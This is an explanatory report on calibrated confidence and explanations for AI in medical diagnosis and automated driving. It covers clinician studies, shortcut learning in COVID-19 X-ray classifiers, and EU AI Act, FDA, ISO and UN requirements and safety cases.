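A stopped car also has time to ask a person. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a driverless Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still extended. Nobody was hit, and as of March 2026 the NTSB had not yet determined the cause. Showing the assistant any flashing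 lights the network had detected, and a calibrated probability that they were active, might have prevented the mistake. It could also have made things worse if the network had missed the lights and the assistant had trusted it.

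## Confidence and explanation in medical assistance

A program can estimate a patient's risk of disease, but the decision to treat also depends on how much treatment would help if the patient is ill and how much harm it would do if not.

### From a predicted risk to a treatment

Let B be the benefit of treating someone who is ill, and H the harm of treating someone who is healthy, for example through side effects or needless surgery. If the probability of illness is p, treatment is worthwhile on average when p · B is greater than (1 − p) · H, which means

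p > H / (B + H)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced in 1975. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 0.10. The threshold is usually low for a short course of antibiotics and much higher for chemotherapy. It can differ between two patients with identical scans, because an operation is riskier for a frail patient. A doctor can allow for these differences only if the program gives a probability rather than just a yes or no.

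Miscalibration can change who gets treated even if the network ranks patients correctly. In this invented example, 1,000 patients fall into three groups and the treatment threshold is 0.10. One network is calibrated, another produces logits twice as large, and a third produces logits half as large.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 200 | 700 |
| Patients who are ill | 60 | 40 | 14 |
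| Calibrated probability | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Probability with doubled logits | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.0004 |
| Probability with halved logits | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.125 |

With the calibrated network, a doctor who follows the threshold treats groups 1 and 2, which include 100 of the 114 ill patients. With doubled logits, the doctor treats only group 1 and leaves another 40 ill patients untreated. With halved logits, the doctor treats everyone, including 886 healthy people. If the harm of treating one healthy person counts as 1 and the benefit of treating one ill person as 9, the net benefit is 700 with the calibrated network, 500 with doubled logits and 140 with halved logits.

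All three networks rank the patients identically, so a ranking test would score them equally. They also give the same yes-or-no answers, because only group 1 has a predicted risk above 0.5. The network with doubled logits is dangerously overconfident that the people in group 2 are healthy, so it underestimates their risk. Temperature scaling would correct both faulty networks, with T = 2 for the doubled logits and T = 0.5 for the halved ones.

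The wording of the result on the screen also matters. "Healthy, confidence 85%" means a 15% risk of disease, which is above the threshold in this example, yet it sounds reassuring.

### When experts disagree about the diagnosis

Testing calibration requires correct answers, which are unavailable for many medical images. Dermatologists often disagree about the same mole, and data sets usually label it by majority vote. Suppose that for each of 100 moles, 70% of dermatologists would diagnose melanoma. The majority label is then "melanoma" for all 100. A network that answers "melanoma" with confidence 0.99 every time looks almost perfectly calibrated against these labels, but a dermatologist chosen at random would agree with it only 70% of the time.

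Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that temperature scaling does not solve this problem when engineers fit it to majority labels. On the disputed moles, the log loss is lowest when the network is certain of the majority answer, so these cases make the fitted temperature lower than the one that would best match the spread of opinion. In an artificial example with one disputed group of points, temperature scaling reduced the ECE against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE against the full spread of labels from 6.3% to 9.6%.

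Tao and colleagues then tested networks on ISIC 2019, a collection of about 25,000 images of eight skin conditions. The table gives one network's ECE, measured against the spread of expert labels.

| Correction | Labels used to fit it | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25.9% |
| Temperature scaling | Majority vote | 18.7% |
| Temperature scaling | One randomly chosen expert per image | 10.1% |
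| Temperature scaling | All nine experts | 9.8% |
| Isotonic regression | All nine experts | 1.8% |

One randomly chosen expert label per image worked almost as well as nine, because across many images these labels reflect how often experts disagree. A hospital may therefore not need a panel of experts for every image, as long as it doesn't always ask the same expert. When only majority labels are available, Tao and colleagues suggest softening them by the network's average uncertainty. This halved the ECE of temperature scaling, to 9.3%, for the network in the table, but lowered it only from 17.0% to 15.5% for another.

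However, the researchers simulated the nine experts by drawing labels from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another. In that table, experts agree with the consensus 75% of the time on average. Every melanoma was therefore equally ambiguous, although real melanomas vary in how obvious they are. On ordinary photographs, each labelled by about 51 people, temperature scaling gave an ECE of 4.3% when fitted to the majority labels and 1.5% when fitted to everyone's labels.

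Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared the two ways of fitting a temperature on the same photographs and on pairs of sentences, where 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. In all nine combinations of model and data, fitting to majority labels gave a worse Brier score against the spread of opinion. This is unsurprising, because Dogah fitted the other temperature using the same kind of label and score as the test. The size of the difference is more informative, averaging only 0.003 for photographs but 0.079 for sentences, where people disagreed more. Neither study measured real disagreement between doctors, so the size of the problem in clinics is still unclear.

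The spread of expert opinion can also differ from the probability of disease. Suppose 70% of dermatologists would diagnose melanoma in each of 100 moles, and biopsies confirm it in 90 of them. The number to compare with a treatment threshold is 0.90. Where a biopsy or later test can settle the diagnosis, engineers should calibrate the model's confidence against that result. Expert opinion is the better target for questions that can't be settled by a later test, such as how severe a rash looks.

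### Networks that detected COVID-19 from markings

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that accurately detected the disease from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to see what they learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, preprint 2020, final version 2021). The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific papers and websites, while the 112,120 without it came from a single US institution. A network could therefore tell the classes apart using any consistent difference between the two sources.

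The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. The researchers tried simpler networks, and also tried counting Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Neither change removed the drop in performance, which left shortcuts as the best explanation.

Explanations helped the researchers identify the shortcuts. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters labelling the left and right sides of the body. The researchers then trained generative networks to make COVID-negative X-rays look COVID-positive, and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed letters and altered the image borders.

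Finally, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of the disease rose with the letter style common among COVID-19 images and fell with the other style. Swapping the letters changed the odds significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients' positions differed between the sources. The metal letter in this report's invented example of an X-ray classifier thus has a real counterpart, and confirming what the maps had suggested required an experiment on the images.

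Testing at another hospital can miss such faults. Patients' positions differed with COVID-19 status in the Spanish data too, so a network that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy there. The researchers also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam came from the front or the back in both collections. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. If a shortcut predicts the disease equally well at two hospitals, a calibration test at the second would not reveal it either.

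A few saliency maps are not enough to rule out shortcuts, so in *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, Gozzi, Giacomello and colleagues (2022) averaged the maps of 200 randomly chosen chest X-rays at a time. The averages were brightest over the lungs, not at the borders. This is some evidence against shortcuts that always appear in the same place. But a marking that determines the model's prediction in 5% of images, each time in a different corner, would barely show in the average.

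*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to search for shortcuts without explaining the diagnostic network. The method trains a "detective" network to respond to one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness, and then checks whether the detective's output separates COVID-19 cases from the rest. Sharpness and contrast each separated the classes in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. Such differences affect the whole image, so a saliency map might not reveal them. However, the method can only test for shortcuts that someone has thought of in advance.

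### What explanations add to a doctor's accuracy

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers need to compare doctors who see the AI's answer and an explanation with doctors who see only the answer. A comparison with unaided doctors would also include the benefit of the answer itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that measured decisions directly, the review classed 23 as positive.

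One of those 23 shows why the count is too favourable. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a network's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. Only the prediction improved accuracy significantly. Of the decisions they changed after seeing the map, 31% changed for the worse. If every change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, these figures imply that the maps changed only about 2% of the 875 decisions.

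In two studies of melanoma diagnosis, an AI program explained its output by naming features that dermatologists look for and marking where each one appeared. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the program than AI without explanations did, but not more accurate.

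In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found that dermatologists diagnosed more accurately when the AI explained its predictions. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with a plain AI prediction, then the same images with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013), or roughly half an image more diagnosed correctly per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze more often on complex lesions and when they disagreed with the AI, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort.

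Since the explanations always came second, some or all of the gain may have come from seeing the images twice. A group that saw the plain prediction both times would have separated the two effects.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed in the diagnosis. One group worked alone. The other three each saw a different form of output from GPT-4, a 2023 language model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The last column below shows how often radiologists followed the model when both its diagnosis and its explanation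 were wrong.

| Output | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Showing radiologists GPT-4's reasoning raised their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points more than showing them the diagnosis alone (P = 0.040). However, asking GPT-4 to reason also changed its diagnoses, which were correct in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. The extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

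To separate the two effects, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format. On these, radiologists scored 77.6% alone, 89.6% with the diagnosis only, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant effect. This comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, so it may understate the benefit of reasoning. In an analysis of all cases that adjusted for the correctness of the model's output, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the reasoning as with the diagnosis only.

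They conclude that reasoning helps doctors notice and correct the model's errors. But radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as without it, so the benefit may have come mainly from cases where the model was right. The list of five did the most harm when the model was wrong, although doctors routinely use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too soon.

### When the advice or the explanation is wrong

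An explanation would be most valuable if it helped a doctor reject a wrong answer. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 US hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Each clinician read short descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary model, and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one that, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in every patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw maps of the X-ray areas that had supposedly influenced the prediction.

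Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without maps and 9.1 points with them, but this difference was not significant. The maps gave clinicians a chance to notice the bias, but on average did little to reduce its effect.

Ud Din and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the result does not depend on the weaknesses of any one explanation method. In an eye-tracking study, doctors paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe, which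 may help explain the result.

A newer experiment introduced errors only into the explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses in 40 cases. They chose first alone, then with a network's recommended dose, and then with both the dose and a list of the factors behind it. The rounds were at least a week apart. The table gives the average difference between the clinicians' doses and the dose three specialists recommended, along with the clinicians' confidence on a scale from 1 to 10.

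| | Error, in units of insulin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| With recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| With dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explanation did not significantly lower the error compared with the recommended dose alone, but it raised confidence by another 0.7 points. Explanations can thus make clinicians more confident without clearly improving their decisions. In ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended dose but secretly replaced the explanation with a false one. They shuffled which factor had which effect, and specialists checked that the false explanations did not fit even a rare medical situation. With these explanations, the benefit on a score combining accuracy and confidence shrank and in some cases became a harm, most of all for clinicians with one to three years of experience.

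This shows that doctors use explanations, and that a bad one can undo the benefit of good advice. But the false explanations contradicted medical knowledge, so an experienced doctor could recognise them. False explanations that sound sensible might do more damage. The ordinary explanations in this experiment carry some of this risk, because He, Ying and colleagues had constrained them to agree with medical knowledge. With the constraints, the top ten factors included 80.6% of those that specialists considered most important, up from 58.6%. This makes the explanations more plausible, but it could also hide cases where the network used a factor wrongly.

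### Showing doctors the network's confidence

Far fewer studies have tested how displayed confidence affects clinicians than how saliency maps do. Ud Din and colleagues class only two of their 51 studies as using uncertainty-based explanations. In one of the most rigorous of the 51, Olya Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) showed 28 clinicians an AI system's breast cancer diagnoses alone, then added a confidence score, a map of the tumour's location, and finally a more detailed map with confidence.

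Clinicians diagnosed less accurately with the detailed displays than with the diagnosis alone. They also found the detailed displays harder to understand, but their trust in the system did not change. Nothing in the review suggests that the researchers varied how well calibrated the confidence was. The result is therefore evidence against detailed displays, but it does not show whether clinicians would benefit from a single calibrated probability.

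Displayed scores gave better results in the earlier study by He, Srinivasan and colleagues, but those results came from members of the public who judged answers about photographs they could not see. A radiologist can see the image and has an opinion before reading the score. To test whether calibration helps radiologists, researchers would need to show two groups of them the same diagnoses, one group with calibrated probabilities and the other with overconfident ones, and compare how many patients each group treats correctly.

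### The dispute over explanation and validation

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, argued that current explanations cannot assure a doctor that a decision about an individual patient is right. A heat map shows where a network found something important, but not what it found there. If the map marks part of a lung, the doctor has to guess whether the network responded to diseased tissue or to something irrelevant in the same place, and is likely to assume it was diseased tissue. Explanation methods can also fail, and the doctor cannot tell whether one has failed for a particular patient.

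They concluded that developers should rely on thorough validation, both on their own data and at other hospitals, because it directly measures whether a system works. They warned against requiring an explanation before a hospital may use a system, but accepted that developers can use explanations to find faults in a model as a whole.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues agree that validation is important but reply that doctors, who are responsible for the diagnosis, also need to understand the reasons for a system's advice. They accept the criticism of heat maps. If a map marks an area that contains both a suspicious feature and a surgeon's pen mark, a dermatologist cannot know which one the network used. To remedy this, they have the program name the feature. They also point out that in the only earlier large study of explanations for skin images, participants mostly ignored the explanations.

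Naming features does not entirely solve the problem. In a concept bottleneck, the diagnosis depends only on the named features, but in other programs it may not. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues gave their 2025 system a separate output layer for the diagnosis to improve accuracy on new images. Unless that layer uses only the named features, the system could name a feature that is present in the image and still base its diagnosis on something else.

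DeGrave and colleagues raise a different objection, that a model can pass validation while using the wrong evidence. They therefore consider explanation a prerequisite for clinical use. Their case partly supports both sides. Testing on Spanish X-rays, which Ghassemi and colleagues would recommend, first revealed the fault, and explanations then helped identify its cause. The explanations also cast doubt on the model's remaining performance, which validation alone would have accepted. But the researchers used them to examine the model as a whole, a use that Ghassemi and colleagues accept.

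Validation cannot guarantee that an individual decision is correct either. It might show that a network is right for 95% of patients with a certain score, but not whether the next patient is among the other 5%. A good explanation might in principle reveal this, for instance if a saliency map highlights a pacemaker when the network reports pneumonia. The two sides disagree about whether doctors can use explanations in this way.

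For heat maps, the best evidence supports Ghassemi and colleagues. The experiments with hospital clinicians and with mammograms were direct tests because some of the AI's advice was wrong, and the explanations did not clearly help people reject that advice in either experiment. The neurosurgeons' results are weaker evidence because the maps may have changed too few decisions to reveal a real benefit.

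The evidence on other kinds of explanation is more promising but less reliable. Ud Din and colleagues report that 16 readers improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases. In another study they report, ten clinicians relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Of the six studies with a dedicated safety test, the review counts only these two as positive. In prostate imaging, ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly, while seven others responded well to explanations based on medical concepts, but these results come from two studies that also differed in design.

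The strongest evidence for explanations from a randomized experiment is the gain from step-by-step reasoning among 101 radiologists. It does not settle the dispute, because the reasoning came with better advice and did not make radiologists less likely to follow wrong diagnoses. A decisive experiment would keep the advice identical, include enough wrong answers, and compare doctors who see an explanation with doctors who take a second look without one. None of the 51 studies in the review measured whether patients did better or whether doctors learned over time when to trust the system.

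## What laws and safety standards require

The main laws and standards for medical AI and automated cars require manufacturers to show that a product is safe and, in medicine, that its users can interpret its output. Calibration results and explanations can help with both, but none of these laws and standards sets a maximum calibration error or prescribes a method of explanation. Manufacturers mostly choose their own measures and limits.

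### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale. EU device law requires that assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The deployer, such as a hospital, has fewer.

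Article 13 of the EU AI Act, on transparency, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". A provider could therefore sell a system without saliency maps if hospitals can interpret its output in some other way.

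Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Explanations can make that harder. In the insulin experiment, they made clinicians more confident without significantly improving their doses, so a provider would need to test how its explanations affect users.

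Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The article sets no minimum accuracy and does not mention calibration. But Article 13 requires that a hospital be able to interpret the system's output, which includes any probability it shows. If software shows 0.95 on reports that are right 85% of the time, its provider would struggle to argue that it complies. The Act thus seems to require calibration indirectly when a system shows users a probability, though no court has ruled on this.

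Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but need not describe what the network computed. The right covers only uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include ranking emergency patients by urgency but not diagnosis in general, so a patient whose X-ray a network misread usually could not rely on Article 86. EU data protection law separately entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

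### When the Act applies, and to which products

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. They will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

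Devices already on the market get more time. If a company starts selling an X-ray classifier in July 2028, it can keep selling new copies of the same model without meeting Articles 13 to 15, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The exact duties for medical devices may also change. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those areas. Until August 2028, makers of AI devices must still comply with the EU's medical device law.

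The amendments also make it easier to check calibration for each group of patients, which may require data on ethnicity or health that privacy law restricts. Providers and hospitals may use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, such as anonymised records, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The new permission does not require hospitals to run these checks.

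Almost none of the Act applies to road vehicles. EU vehicle approval law is one of the product laws listed in Section B of Annex I, to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. Articles 13 to 15 are not among them, so the Act does not directly require a carmaker to calibrate or explain a pedestrian detector. However, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, and according to the amendments, vehicle law is expected to include corresponding requirements eventually.

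### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices under binding law, but its guidance only recommends ways to comply. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the agency's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". A company that doesn't follow the guidance still has to satisfy the FDA's reviewers another way.

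Under a 2016 law, some decision-support software for doctors is not a medical device. To qualify for this exemption, the software must let doctors independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. It also must not analyse medical images, so a chest X-ray classifier is a medical device however good its explanations are.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, revised in January 2026, advises developers on how to meet these conditions. It recommends a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. Most of this information describes the software as a whole, so a developer could follow the advice without faithfully explaining each prediction.

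The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 for AI that does count as a device (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It later placed the final version on its B-list of topics it intends to address if resources allow. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* summarises the main expectations: a clear description of the model, validation across representative populations, early attention to bias, and monitoring after sale.

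The draft also recommends that developers explain any calibration of the model's output and how they chose its thresholds, and that they report performance with confidence intervals, including for subgroups of patients. These intervals express uncertainty about average performance. From an accuracy of 92%, with an interval from 90% to 94%, a doctor cannot tell how likely the next report is to be wrong. The doctor would need a calibrated probability for each patient, and the draft sets no limit on the error in these probabilities.

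### ISO standards for cars

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers danger that arises when nothing is broken, for example when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sun. It requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger such failures, search for unknown ones, and set criteria for acceptable risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies these ideas to AI. These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

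*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines what these texts imply for explanations. ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a property that affects safety. Developers must analyse how a triggering condition can cause an error in an AI component and how that error can spread through the system. They must also use complete and representative training data and monitor the system in use. Calibrated confidence could help with that monitoring. For instance, a sudden drop in average confidence could indicate that a camera is dirty.

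The researchers turned the ISO texts and AMLAS, a guide to arguing that machine learning is safe, into 19 criteria and assessed which kinds of explanation could in principle meet each one. Grad-CAM fully met 2 and SHAP met 4. A structural causal model, which draws arrows from causes to effects and estimates their strength, met 16 and partly met the other 3. An engineer studying a hazard needs to trace a chain of events, such as low sun washing out the image, the detector missing a cyclist, and the car failing to brake. SHAP ranks factors by importance but cannot show which factor led to which.

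This result depends partly on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards. They took "cause" to mean something that would change the outcome if an engineer altered it, and they accept that other readings would favour causal models less. Their experiment also shows that an explanation of the right type may still be incomplete. They altered 1,996 driving clips in seven ways, including fog, rain and darkness. The causal model found a path from only three of the alterations to a change in the car's planned route, but comparing the altered clips with the originals showed an effect for all seven. In a set of failures that gave no warning, SHAP listed the actual alteration among its top five factors in only 52.9% of cases.

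Older safety standards were written for software that behaves predictably and passes fixed tests. BSC, a supercomputing centre in Barcelona, sees a fundamental gap between those standards and deep learning, whose behaviour depends on data and is partly random. Beemelmanns and colleagues, whose test car displayed attention maps and calibrated uncertainty, make a similar point about ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

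### United Nations rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted two versions of the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves, at least under certain conditions. The UN Regulation, number 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), is binding in countries that apply it, which are expected to include EU members and Japan. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each of these countries decides separately whether to adopt it, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force.

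A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists what this involves:

- an audited system for managing safety over the product's whole life
- simulations, track tests and road trials, with proof that the test methods are credible
- monitoring and reporting after the cars are on the road
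- a device in each car that records safety-relevant data

The central document is a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Minutes published in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) confirm that the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". Manufacturers therefore decide whether to include calibration results or explanations in their evidence. More detailed guidance could be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), but it will not create new duties.

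| Text | Status | Explanation | Confidence | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Users must be able to interpret the output | Calibration not mentioned | None |
| US law on decision-support software | Binding condition for not being a device | Doctors must be able to review the basis of a recommendation | Not mentioned | None |
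| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Guidance | Describe the model and its output clearly | Explain any calibration | None |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Identify what triggers dangerous behaviour | No set measure | Developer sets criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Trace how AI errors arise and spread | No set measure | Developer sets criteria |
| UN Regulation 185 | Binding where applied | Argue that the whole system is safe | No set measure | None for calibration |

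### Calibration and explanations in a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) stresses that developers of automated cars can no longer just collect the documents a standard requires, but must also argue how each piece of evidence contributes to safety.

Suppose a carmaker claims that its planner can rely on the pedestrian detector's probabilities. The planner brakes whenever the chance of hitting someone is above 1%, so the probabilities need to be accurate around and below that value. The best evidence would be how often a pedestrian was present when the predicted probability was low, with separate figures for children, darkness and rain. An overall expected calibration error (ECE) would be weak evidence because most of the predictions it averages have no effect on braking, and its value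 depends on how the predictions are binned.

Even good calibration evidence may cover too few cases. A test of 3,000 cases without a miss only rules out a miss rate above about one in 1,000. If the carmaker's fleet encounters a million cases a day in which the detector estimates the chance of a pedestrian at below 0.1%, that test would still be consistent with up to about 1,000 missed pedestrians a day. Testers would need about 3 million cases without a miss to show that the rate is below one in a million.

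Carmakers can reduce this burden by adding a second sensor, but then they have to argue that the two sensors fail independently. If the camera and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if the radar misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the camera misses, both will miss one in 10,000, or 100 times as many. Calibration tests on each sensor alone would not reveal this dependence.

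Explanations are more useful for finding hazards than for proving that none remain. Suppose saliency maps suggest that a detector relies on the stripes of a pedestrian crossing. Engineers could erase the stripes from 1,000 images of pedestrians and rerun the detector. If it found 950 people before and only 700 after, the carmaker would have to fix the detector or show how the car protects people who cross elsewhere. If it found 945 after, that would be good evidence that the detector doesn't rely heavily on the stripes. In both cases it might still rely on another shortcut.

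Some legal requirements are too vague for a single test. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) cites a rule that a car should aim to move steadily within its lane to avoid confusing other road users. No official measure exists for this, so the manufacturer has to show how the car behaves in relevant situations. A record of the detections and probabilities behind each steering movement could help an assessor understand that behaviour, provided it accurately reflects what the software used.

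Safety evidence also goes out of date. Retraining a detector can change both its calibration and the features it relies on, so the carmaker has to repeat the tests before releasing an update. Monitoring on the road can reveal changes that the tests missed, but to check calibration, someone has to establish what was actually in front of the car. That is easiest after a crash or a sudden stop. A sample of only those events would contain far more failures than ordinary driving does and make the calibration figures misleading, so the carmaker also has to check a random sample of uneventful trips.
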